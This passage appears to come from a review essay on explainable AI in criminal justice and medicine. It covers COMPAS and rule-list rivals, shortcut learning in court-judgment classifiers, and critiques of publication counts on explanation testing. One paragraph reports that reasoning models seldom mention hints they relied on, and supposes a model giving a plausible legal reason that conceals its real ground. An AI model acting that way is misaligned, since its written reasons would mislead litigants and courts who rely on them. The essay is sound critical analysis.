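COMPAS, the secret tool that predicted Loomis's risk of reoffending, is not known to be a deep network. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents were ever in jail, and gives a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 8 or more count as high risk. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) lists Florida, Michigan and Wisconsin among the states that use COMPAS. New Jersey, Kentucky and others use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose scoring rules are public.

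Deep classifiers are more common in police work, especially face recognition. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) lists identification, forensic analysis, predictive policing and risk assessment among the main uses of AI in the field. FedScoop reports that the FBI listed 50 uses of AI in 2025, up from 19 the year before, and that the department's uses include face recognition.

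Classifiers that predict judgments are mainly a research topic, but general-purpose AI is closer to being used in court. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that judges in California are testing an AI assistant and that the parties won't know whether it is being used to review their case.

### Simple rivals to COMPAS

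In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts, including age, sex and criminal record. The table combines figures from Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* and Lin, Jung and colleagues' *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020).

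| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| "Will not reoffend" for everyone | 52% |
| Single participants, on average | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |
| Simple formula with the same seven facts | 66.6% |
| Participants' majority vote | 67% |

A formula with only two facts, age and the number of earlier convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected that the participants had an unfair advantage over judges. Participants saw only relevant facts and learned after every answer whether they had been right, while judges read a great deal of irrelevant material and rarely learn what happened later. Lin and colleagues tested this objection with 645 new participants. They replicated the original result, but in three other datasets the algorithms did better than people. For violent crime, where 11% of defendants reoffended, COMPAS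 was right 89% of the time, the same accuracy as predicting that nobody would reoffend. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

The objection is a reason to prefer statistics to intuition, but not to prefer complex models to simple ones. Lin and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. It scored 68% on the original data, compared with 65% for COMPAS, and matched COMPAS on violent crime.

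Rudin's group went further and looked for the best short list of rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, search for the list that minimises:

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The constant λ sets how much accuracy an extra rule must add to earn its place. The computer builds lists rule by rule and drops an unfinished list as soon as it can prove that no way of finishing it would beat the best list found so far. It therefore ends with a proof that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better on the training data. For the Broward County defendants, it found this list:

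1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict that he will reoffend.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict the same.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict the same.
4. Otherwise, predict that the defendant will not reoffend.

This list is about as accurate as COMPAS. A 22-year-old with two prior offences can see why it classifies him as a future offender, and that it would not do so if he were 24. He can check his age and number of prior offences, and he can dispute the rule itself. Angelino and colleagues warn that such a list cannot be used to make policy, because it only predicts and doesn't take into account how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

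Wang and colleagues tested readable models more widely, on predicting six kinds of crime over both six months and two years. No black box did significantly better than the readable models on any of these 12 tasks, and the readable models generally beat both COMPAS and the PSA. But models trained in Florida or Kentucky did not transfer well to the other state.

Nobody has shown that predicting reoffending from records like these requires a deep network, and a court that uses a short rule list needs no post-hoc explanation. This strongly supports Rudin's position on this kind of task. But a rule that is wrong about a third of the time is a weak reason to jail someone, even if the rule is clear.

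The result provides little evidence about images and text. No short list of rules can match a face to a database. The evidence on court documents is mixed, partly because some datasets contain telltale words that even a very simple model can use.

### Two explanations of one secret score

When outsiders cannot run a model, their explanations of it can depend on what they assume, as in the dispute over race and COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the model and found that its score did not seem to vary linearly with age, although its creator had said it did and ProPublica had assumed so. When they subtracted a nonlinear age effect, the scores no longer necessarily depended on race.

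Both analyses are post-hoc explanations, and they differ on the factor a defendant might most want to challenge. Published accounts even conflict about the model's inputs. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* lists race among them, while Chicago Policy Review writes that the model does not explicitly take race into account. Anyone with access to the model could check this in minutes.

### Classifiers that read court cases

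Researchers can compare explanations of a deep classifier's predictions about court cases with the reasons lawyers give. Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021), in *ILDC for CJPE*, collected almost 35,000 cases from the Supreme Court of India and deleted the final passages that stated the decision. Their best network processed each document in overlapping chunks and predicted whether the court had accepted the appeal. It was right 78% of the time, against 61% for a logistic regression on numerical summaries of the documents. Five legal experts averaged 94%, but on only 56 cases.

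Malik and colleagues explained a prediction by removing one chunk of text at a time and measuring how much the network's confidence fell. They repeated this with sentences inside the chunks that mattered, and kept about 40% of those sentences. The experts had marked the sentences they thought justified the outcome. Only about a third of the text selected by either the method or an expert was selected by both.

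This figure is hard to interpret because the experts marked very different amounts. Three looked for every substantive and procedural reason, while two often marked the bare minimum. If an expert marks 10% of a document and the method marks 40%, the overlap cannot exceed a quarter, even if the method marks everything the expert did. Malik and colleagues also report no comparison with randomly chosen sentences.

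A more serious problem is that the network relied most on the end of each document, where, as Malik and colleagues note, the court usually sets out its rationale. The network was therefore partly recognising a decision from the court's own reasoning, which a judge with an undecided case would not have. The researchers did remove the judges' names, because legal experts told them that a judge's identity can strongly indicate the outcome. A litigant would have good reason to want an explanation that revealed such a shortcut.

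### The word "represented"

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found clear shortcuts in classifiers that use the court's statement of the facts to predict whether it found a violation. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on formal grounds without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. The dataset labelled them all "no violation".

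Almost all the inadmissible cases began with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In the other cases, this information was in a section that the dataset left out. The network learned to use this difference. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the prediction flipped.

The network also used paragraph numbers, which were lower in inadmissible cases. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for perfect predictions, fell from 81.2 on normal test documents to 51.2 when the researchers deleted the numbers. A network trained without the numbers scored 82.7, so the shortcut had not improved performance.

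Santosh and colleagues then tried to stop the network from using three other clues: the country accused, the length of the document and telltale words that a legal expert had picked out. They added small networks that tried to guess these clues from the main network's internal values, and trained the main network to classify well while making those guesses fail:

main network's loss = error on the case − λ × error in guessing the clues

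To see whether this helped, the researchers used Integrated Gradients to rank the paragraphs of each case. If an expert had marked eight paragraphs as relevant, for example, the researchers counted how many of those were in the top eight.

| Ranking of paragraphs | Matches, predicting any violation | Matches, predicting which rights were violated |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.2% | 36.7% |
| Original network | 29.7% | 40.1% |
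| Paragraph numbers removed | 31.5% | 41.9% |
| Other clues suppressed too | 34.5% | 46.0% |

The paragraphs that Integrated Gradients ranked highest for the original network matched the expert's choices hardly more often than random paragraphs did. Suppressing the clues improved the match slightly and lowered accuracy by about a point or less. The low matches could mean that the network still relies on irrelevant text or that Integrated Gradients doesn't correctly identify what it relies on. The experiments with "represented" and the paragraph numbers are much stronger evidence, because they involved changing the input and observing the output. Simple decision trees that used only single words were nearly as accurate as the deep networks, and the expert could see from them which words to suspect.

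The mislabelled cases affected other research too. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked the same dataset and found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" were labelled correctly. They built a new dataset with cases up to December 2025, and their classifier had an F1 score of 77 on it.

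They then tested two methods that extract passages as reasons for a prediction. One, MaRC, searches for short passages that preserve the prediction by themselves and whose removal destroys it. The other, ISR, tries several attribution methods on each document and keeps the passages whose removal changes the output most. Two measures of faithfulness compare the classifier's confidence p in its original prediction with and without the passages R:

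sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(whole text) − p(R alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(whole text) − p(text without R))

The researchers rescaled both measures using a blank document as the baseline. MaRC scored 0.61 and 0.78, well above random passages at 0.25 and 0.45. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62.

A legal expert who saw only the extracted passages was much less impressed. In nine of ten cases for ISR and seven of ten for MaRC, the passages neither supported a violation nor were enough to establish one. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". Another expert, who selected whole paragraphs by hand, used less text than MaRC and gave far more convincing reasons.

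The evaluation used only ten cases and one evaluator, but the result is clear enough to rule out giving these passages to a litigant. It is weaker evidence that the classifier had bad grounds, since nobody can judge a legal reason from a broken phrase, and longer passages might have read better. The high faithfulness scores are also uncertain, because neither MaRC nor ISR came out best when the researchers removed passages and retrained the network.

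### Language models that write legal reasons

Language models can write fluent reasons in a lawyer's vocabulary, which solves the problem of broken phrases. In *PROSLEX* (2026), legal experts rated models' explanations of which Indian statute applied to a case. GPT-4, by then an old model, did best, and the paper concludes that all the models tested could produce high-quality explanations. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 scored only 37 points out of 100 for a written judgment in a Polish qualifying exam. Newer models may well do much better.

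Some researchers use a language model to grade legal texts because experts are expensive. *AppellateGen* (2026) found moderate to strong agreement between its automated grader and four legal experts on 50 cases, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.77. Namazov and colleagues had less success with three older open models. The best agreed only modestly with their expert (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the uncertainty around that estimate ran from almost no agreement to a good deal of it. The two studies used different tasks, so their results do not contradict each other.

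None of these ratings measures faithfulness. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of models that reason in writing. When these models had demonstrably relied on a hint, their written reasoning mentioned it in under 20% of cases. If such a model decided against an applicant because of the country she was complaining about, it could produce a legally sound reason that never mentioned the country.

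Namazov and colleagues cite Elena Esposito's argument that the decision needs explaining, not the machine's internal processes. Similarly, a human judge's written reasons justify the outcome without describing what happened in the judge's brain, and a higher court can check that justification. On this view, a plausible reason that survives appeal is good enough in law.

Judging a model's decision by the quality of its written reasons works when only one outcome is legally defensible. In a close case, a capable model could write a respectable judgment for either side, so its reasons would not show why it chose one. Changing which country is accused in the file and running the model again could reveal an unstated reason for the decision, which is what an appeal court would most want to examine.

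### Judges and lay people with scores

Most research on COMPAS compares people with algorithms, which cannot show what an explanation adds to a score. Santosh and colleagues mention one small study that came close to testing this, in which users did not find highlighted text from a case classifier useful for making their own predictions.

There is more evidence about scores by themselves. Wang and colleagues summarise Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where the gap between white and black defendants' release rates apparently widened after judges began to use the PSA. Release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups within each county, but the overall gap grew because judges in different counties applied the scores differently. They did so even though the PSA's rules are public and the score is readable. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues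 varied whether a judge saw the PSA, and reported in 2023 that it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

These studies show that even when everyone understands a defendant's score, the outcome can still depend on how the local judge treats it. They don't test explanations of deep classifiers.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Medicine has more of this evidence, and it is usually easier to interpret. Many of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed were poor, but researchers could often compare the clinicians' answers with a biopsy or later diagnosis.

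A court that jails a defendant never learns what he would have done if released. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and 140 of those released reoffend. The reoffending rate if all 1,000 had been released could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 300 jailed defendants would have reoffended, to 44%, if all of them would have. Any claim about a classifier's accuracy on all 1,000 therefore depends on a guess about what those 300 would have done.

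The gap can also distort what a classifier learns. If judges release young men only when a parent comes to court and promises to supervise them, and the records don't mention parents, a classifier trained on those released may learn that young men are low risk. An explanation that gave "young man" as a reason for a low score would be faithful to the classifier, but a judge who relied on it could release young men who have no such supervision. The pneumonia model made the same kind of mistake when it rated asthma patients as low risk.

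Even for people who are released, the records don't measure crime directly. Lin and colleagues counted new arrests in three of their datasets and returns to prison in the fourth, while Wang and colleagues counted charges that led to a conviction. Arrests depend on policing as well as behaviour. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's remark that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. A judge may therefore mistake a correct explanation of why someone is likely to be arrested for a reason to think he is dangerous.

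For classifiers of judgments, the outcome is always on record, but lawyers can dispute whether it was right. Malik and colleagues' five experts agreed with the Supreme Court in 89% to 98% of cases, and with each other in 86% to 95%. The experts differed more about the reasons. Santosh and colleagues note that the European Court sometimes uses the same doctrine to find a violation in one case and none in another. They know of no study that measures how much experts agree on which passages are relevant in that court's cases, so it is unclear how closely a good classifier should match the experts' choices.

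### Planting errors in the file

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by planting errors and testing whether explanations help people find them. They could add someone else's conviction to some past case files, and score others with a classifier they trained to rely on the police station listed in the file. Judges and defence lawyers would then decide which scores to challenge. One group would see only the score, a second would also see the data the classifier used, and a third would see the score, the data and an explanation.

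Comparing the last two groups would test Karlan and Kugelberg's view that alternatives such as access to the data usually make an explanation unnecessary. The researchers would count how many planted errors the lawyers found and how many sound scores they challenged. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors found, they would need about 390 files with errors in each group. This is feasible with a few dozen lawyers if the analysis accounts for each lawyer reading many files.

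Face recognition is even better suited to such experiments, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Examiners could judge matches with and without explanations, much as radiologists have done with scans. For classifiers of court judgments, researchers would have to use documents written before the decision and have several lawyers independently mark the relevant passages.

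A trial in real courts would still be needed to show whether explanations change who goes to jail. The Dane County trial suggests that courts will accept random assignment of a score. A similar trial could give every judge the score but only some judges and defence lawyers the explanation. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers could also use the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to estimate what some of those jailed by strict judges would have done if released. If explanations led to more successful challenges of wrong scores and no more challenges of right ones, courts would have a practical reason to require them, beyond any duty they owe the defendant.

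## What publication records can and cannot show about readiness

Counting a field's papers is faster and cheaper than running experiments with doctors and judges. A publication record consists of the titles, abstracts, dates, keywords and citations that databases hold, sometimes with facts that someone has coded from the papers. Such records are good evidence of what researchers work on and how they test it, but poor evidence that an explanation is ready for use. The most striking figure taken from them, that fewer than 1% of papers test explanations with people, is almost certainly an underestimate.

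### Keywords, readers and language models

Counting keywords is the easiest way to study a publication record. Without opening a paper, researchers can search a database for a phrase such as "explainable AI", download the matching entries, and use software to count papers by year, country and topic and to add up citations.

In a hand-coded review, people read the papers and answer the same questions about each one, such as whether it tested an explanation with users. This takes a long time. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review by Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, assessed 565 full reports to select the 371 it analysed. More recently, researchers have used language models to read the papers. A model can answer twenty questions about hundreds of papers, but it mostly records the papers' claims and adds its own mistakes.

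### From growth to "maturity"

Some researchers treat keyword counts as evidence that a field is maturing. Rosário and Dias (2025), in *Illuminating Industry Evolution*, searched the Scopus database for work on explainable AI in industry and analysed 98 publications. Together, these had 1,068 citations and an h-index of 18, meaning that 18 of them had at least 18 citations each. They take this as confirmation of "topic maturity". But 98 papers showing that explanations fail in factories could have the same h-index. The article also prints two versions of its search. One accepts papers tagged with any of three keywords, while the other requires the phrase "decision making", so they would probably return different papers.

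Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, draw the same kind of inference from a larger set of documents. They retrieved 3,000 documents from the open database OpenAlex, kept 1,521, and found a steep rise in output after 2020. They infer "growing maturity" from this activity and the citation scores of leading researchers. Their documents average 123 citations, which is very high, so the search may have favoured famous papers. They acknowledge that bibliometric indicators can miss the methodological depth of individual studies.

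The list of the field's most cited papers shows why citations can't measure its success. Rudin's paper arguing that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions ranks second, with 8,270 citations. Those citations all count toward the field's total, even when they come from researchers who agree with her that much of the field is a mistake.

Paper counts measure attention, which can grow because of a new law, more funding or free software that makes heatmaps easy to produce. Methods can also multiply because none of them works well. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare explanation research with deep learning, where methods also came before theory. Deep learning researchers could tell that a new method was better when it made fewer errors on shared benchmarks. Explanation research has no agreed measure of progress, so a new method rarely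 replaces an old one.

A more favourable reading, which Moshkovitz and colleagues partly accept, is that different tasks may need different methods, just as a hospital needs many kinds of scanner. A count of methods is consistent with both readings. Deciding between them requires testing whether the methods do what their users need.

### Where the 0.7% comes from

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count tests of explainability with people across the field. They worked with a professional librarian for three months to develop their search of Scopus, which includes preprints as well as published papers. They left out reviews, workshop papers and work in languages other than English.

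| Step | Papers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Title or abstract has a phrase such as "explainable AI" | 18,254 | 100% |
| It also has a phrase that suggests testing with people | 253 | 1.39% |
| The paper is on topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| The paper reports an evaluation with people | 128 | 0.70% |

Three people with a background in explainable AI scored each of the 253 papers. They removed 16 off-topic papers, such as philosophical arguments and summaries of the field. Of the remaining 237 papers, 109 had no human evaluation, although their abstracts contained phrases that suggested one. Some of these papers claimed that the model was explainable by design and so needed no test. Others compared explanations with labels people had made earlier, which Suh and colleagues did not count as an evaluation with people.

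This part of the study is careful. It found that even among papers that mention users or human feedback in this way, only 54% tested their explanations with people. The 0.7% figure is much weaker. Suh and colleagues divided 128 by 18,254, which assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers contained a human evaluation, although nobody read them to check.

### What the search string leaves out

Suh and colleagues published their search query, so anyone can check which papers it would miss. To narrow 18,254 papers to 253, they searched Scopus for "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" directly or almost directly before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluate", "validate", "feedback" or "interview", with some variations in their endings. The second list does not include "study", so the search would miss a paper that described its work with people only as a "user study".

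| Phrase in the abstract | Does it match? |
|---|---|
| "user evaluation" | Yes |
| "human feedback" | Yes |
| "user study" | No |
| "reader study" | No |
| "twelve radiologists rated the heatmaps" | No |

The search omits "user study", the field's usual name for this kind of research, so a paper that uses the term is counted only if its abstract also contains a matching phrase. The omission matters even more in medicine, because the search also has no terms for doctors, clinicians, radiologists or experts. If an abstract on explainable AI described a reader study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed moles with and without explanations, the paper would be among the 18,254 but not the 253, and the calculation would treat it as having no human test. The search would also miss a paper that describes its user study only in the main text.

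The search also returns some irrelevant papers. For example, "human feedback" often refers to a way of training language models, which is unrelated to testing explanations. Reading the 253 papers corrected errors of this kind, but it could not recover papers that the search had excluded.

The first half of the search, which finds papers on explainable AI, has a similar gap. It requires either "XAI" or a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "ML". It does not match "interpretable deep learning" or "saliency map", so it could miss some of the work most relevant to deep classifiers.

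Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search was too narrow and missed nine tenths of the human evaluations, the true share would be only 7%. Other searches suggest that it missed a large share, but perhaps less than nine tenths. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 using broader terms, including "user-study". After removing duplicates, they screened 8,226 records by title and abstract and kept 1,346, of which 274 concerned healthcare.

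They then applied strict conditions. For example, they rejected studies in which a person had played the part of the AI and studies whose participants lacked the relevant knowledge, such as lay people judging breast cancer predictions. Even so, 82 user studies remained, almost two thirds of the number Suh and colleagues found across all fields.

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 belonged among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%, though this is only a rough guide because the two collections came from different searches. The 0.7% figure is too low to quote as a fact about the field, but most papers in this very broad literature probably do not test anything with people.

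Researchers could resolve much of this uncertainty with little work by drawing 300 papers at random from the 18,001 that nobody read and checking them for human evaluations. If they found 15, they could estimate that about 900 of the unread papers contain one.

### Why other counts are higher

Several teams have reviewed smaller sets of papers and found that much larger shares included human evaluations. In one such review, which Suh and colleagues cite, Meike Nauta and colleagues examined about 300 papers from leading AI conferences. They found that one in five had tested its method with users and one in three had offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that looked good.

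| Who counted | Which papers | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from all fields | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine learning conferences | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | About 300 from leading AI conferences | About 20% |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer imaging | At least 28% |

These figures mostly measure different things. Suh and colleagues divide by every paper that mentions explainable AI in its title or abstract, including those that merely apply SHAP to a new dataset. The conference papers are more likely to propose an explanation method, so their authors have more reason to test one. In cancer imaging, researchers often work with radiologists, who can look at the heatmaps. The 28% includes only studies that relied mainly on experts or users. Another 20% used mixed methods, which usually included expert feedback.

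User studies are more common at some venues than others, even within computer science. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that they appear more often at conferences on human-computer interaction, which their analysis did not include. They repeated their count on two conferences and found user studies in 19% of papers from CVPR, which covers computer vision, and 20% from ACL, which covers language processing. The fractions they publish suggest that these results rest on only 26 and 56 papers, fewer than the 79 and 108 they say they analysed, so the difference from 11% could easily be chance.

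Explanation can also seem rare when the denominator includes studies that never attempted it. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covered all machine learning studies of brain tumours on MRI scans, whether or not they used an explanation method. Only 40 of the 213 studies (18.8%) did. If about half of those 40 checked their explanations in some way, as in cancer imaging generally, only about one in ten of the brain tumour studies would have a checked explanation.

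Some reviews collect only papers with user evaluations, so they cannot show what share of explainable AI papers include one. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, analysed 97 such papers from five years, and *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* covers 73. These counts depend on where the reviewers searched and what they accepted. The reviews are more useful for learning how researchers carry out user evaluations.

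### What a language model found in 617 papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues searched for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability" in the abstracts of papers from six recent meetings of three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to pick out the papers that were primarily about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about those 617 papers.

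According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method. Only 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve, although about 20% emphasised theory. About 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful, 17% proposed a new measure of quality, and 11% reported a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers have been developing methods before agreeing on what the methods are for.

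To check the model, they answered 25 of the questions themselves, each for a randomly chosen paper, and their answers matched the model's 22 times, or 88%. The model had given more than 12,000 answers. With a sample of 25, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample also averages just over one check per question, so they may never have checked an answer about user studies.

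The model's errors matter most for rare features. If no paper had a user study but the model wrongly labelled 12% of them as having one, the result would be 12%, slightly more than the reported 11%. Errors on this scale are unlikely, because it is usually obvious whether a paper describes a user study. It is harder to judge whether a paper contains a formal definition of explanation, so the 11% for that feature is less reliable. A fair number of errors would make little difference to the 77% for new methods.

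The questions also concern what papers claim, so a paper counts towards the 56% if it reports testing faithfulness, no matter which of the conflicting measures it used or how badly its method did. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and do not use the model to judge scientific merit.

Whether interpretable design looks more or less common than post-hoc explanation depends on which papers are counted. About half of the conference papers claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction, and a quarter claimed to study post-hoc explanations. In the cancer imaging papers that Fotopoulos and colleagues read, 6% used only interpretable models and 82% used only post-hoc methods.

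### Thirty-four people who use explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people with direct experience of explanation methods. Of the 43 who answered, 9 had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. Each described a recent project and could choose several answers to most questions.

| Answer | Respondents out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Used attributions | 24 |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
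| Chose a method because it was popular | 16 |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 10 |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 15 |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to users | 15 |
| Said the method helped significantly or moderately | 26 |

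Eight of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, which treats plausibility as proof of faithfulness. The 24 who used attributions used 16 different techniques between them.

Most respondents were nevertheless satisfied, but this is hard to interpret because nearly half did not know how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

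The survey is also weaker evidence about practice than its name suggests, because about 71% of the 34 respondents worked at universities and only 18% in industry. Fewer than one in ten gave healthcare or medicine as their research area, and only three mentioned complying with regulations as a goal. People working in hospitals or for manufacturers might answer quite differently.

The survey suggests a gap between what researchers publish and what people use. Attributions and saliency maps were the main subject of only 18% of the conference papers, but 71% of the respondents had used attributions. A method can become less popular at conferences and still be the standard tool elsewhere.

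### Cancer imaging

The review by Fotopoulos and colleagues is closer to what a hospital needs to know. They searched PubMed and Scopus for studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explainable AI to cancer on scans such as CT, MRI and mammograms. Of the 371 studies included, 200 appeared in 2024. Interpreted in the same way as the keyword counts, this would mean the field is maturing very quickly.

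| What the studies reported | Studies out of 371 |
|---|---|
| Only post-hoc explanations | 305 |
| No validation of the explanations | 178 |
| Validation mainly by experts or users | 104 |
| Validation by mixed methods | 74 |
| Validation mainly by quantitative measures | 10 |
| Shared code | 65 |
| Full or partial integration into decision support | 45 |

Nearly half of the studies did not check their explanations, and the rest checked them less thoroughly than the word "validation" suggests. Experts typically judged whether an explanation looked reasonable, which tests only its plausibility. Most of the quantitative measures, such as AUROC, assessed the classifier's predictions rather than the explanations. Fewer than a third of the studies that used SHAP had experts judge whether its results made clinical sense.

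Explanations may be checked even less often than Fotopoulos and colleagues found, because they excluded studies that mentioned explainability only superficially. A paper on a new classifier that just added a heatmap on its last page might have been excluded, and such heatmaps are probably the least likely to have been checked.

Up to 2023, 11 of 171 studies (6%) reported that their system was at least partly integrated into software that supports clinical decisions. In 2024, 34 of 200 (17%) did. Fotopoulos and colleagues at one point describe these 34 as deployed in clinical workflows, but elsewhere they count partial integration too and conclude that most systems are still prototypes. The combined total of 45 is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many systems doctors were using. Fotopoulos and colleagues also warn that the popularity of explanation methods in research, combined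 with weak validation, may lead people to overestimate clinical readiness.

A hand-coded review can show, for example, how often studies of different types of scan validate their explanations. About three quarters of the mammography and ultrasound studies did so in some way, compared with fewer than half of the CT and MRI studies. A funder could use this to see where checks are most lacking.

### Grading readiness

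*Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of software designed to detect depression or anxiety from a person's voice, and grades the systems for clinical readiness. Some studies used several datasets, so the review covers 37 evaluations and assesses each by five indicators.

| Indicator | Evaluations out of 37 |
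|---|---|
| More than 1,000 participants | 3 |
| Tested on an independent dataset | 12 |
| Data collected prospectively | 14 |
| Tested in a real clinical or community setting | 3 |
| Used an explanation method or interpretable model | 16 |

Nine evaluations received a low grade, 24 a moderate grade and 4 a high grade. None met all five indicators. A high grade required testing on an independent dataset and at least one of three other things: more than 1,000 participants, prospective data or a real-world test. A moderate grade was much easier to get, and 12 evaluations earned it solely for having between 100 and 1,000 participants.

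Explainability was one of the five indicators but did not affect the grade. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reason that a model nobody has tested on independent data is not ready, however well people can interpret it. That is true, but it does not show that a well-tested model is ready without explanations. By leaving explainability out of the grade, they in effect adopt London's view that performance is what counts, without arguing for it.

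The indicator is also easy to meet. An evaluation met it by applying SHAP, showing where a network's attention fell, or plotting how the model grouped its inputs. Nobody had to show that the result was faithful or that it helped a psychiatrist. So a system could meet the indicator with a false explanation, and a clinic can't tell from a "high" grade whether it could explain a result to a patient.

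Muntean-Codrea and colleagues say they fixed their grading scheme in advance, but they registered their plan publicly only after searching the literature. Brak and colleagues did the same with their brain tumour review. Late registration lets readers see the plan, but it can't prove that the reviewers chose their criteria before they knew what the studies contained.

### Poor tests, missing failures and old systems

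Hand-coded reviews are most informative about how researchers test explanations, and their findings are discouraging. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 user-study papers they reviewed had some basic weaknesses, such as no comparison with a baseline, no placebo explanations, or participants and tasks unlike those in real use. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues included in their review, 13 did not say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously bad alternative. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts* reports that few medical studies tested for statistical significance, which led to overly optimistic conclusions.

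If there were twice as many such tests, the percentages in every table would rise, but a hospital would learn little more. A keyword count cannot measure the quality of studies. Reviewers can grade it, as Ud Din and colleagues did for the 51 reader studies in their review.

Publication records also leave out unpublished failures. Suppose that 100 teams test explanations that make no difference to doctors' decisions. By the usual standard of significance, two or three teams will find an improvement by chance. If those teams publish and most of the others don't, a reviewer will find a small literature in which explanations usually seem to help, and reading it more carefully will not reveal the missing studies.

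Publication records are also out of date when they appear. Fotopoulos and colleagues published their review in 2026 but covered nothing after 2024. Only seven of the studies they reviewed mainly used explanations in words, and one of those examined GPT-4. A review of older papers therefore provides almost no evidence about the explanations that today's general-purpose models write.

Changes in vocabulary make the delay worse. At ICLR, the share of explanation papers about "mechanistic interpretability", which studies the internal workings of networks, rose from 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Suh and colleagues' search would not match that phrase. A keyword count could therefore fall because researchers had adopted a new term, even if their interest in explanation had not declined.

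### Lists of authorised devices

Papers reveal little about products, because a company can sell a classifier without publishing how the classifier explains its outputs. Regulators' lists of authorised medical devices supply some of the missing information. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, who found that the FDA had authorised more than 900 devices with AI. Of the 717 for radiology, only 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively, and 56 (8%) had been tested with a human working with the device.

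A list like this is better evidence of what hospitals can buy than any count of papers. The 717 radiology devices far outnumber the 45 systems in the cancer imaging review that were integrated into decision support, although it is unknown how much the two groups overlap. But authorisation shows only that a regulator allowed a product onto the market, not how many hospitals use it or whether doctors look at its explanations.

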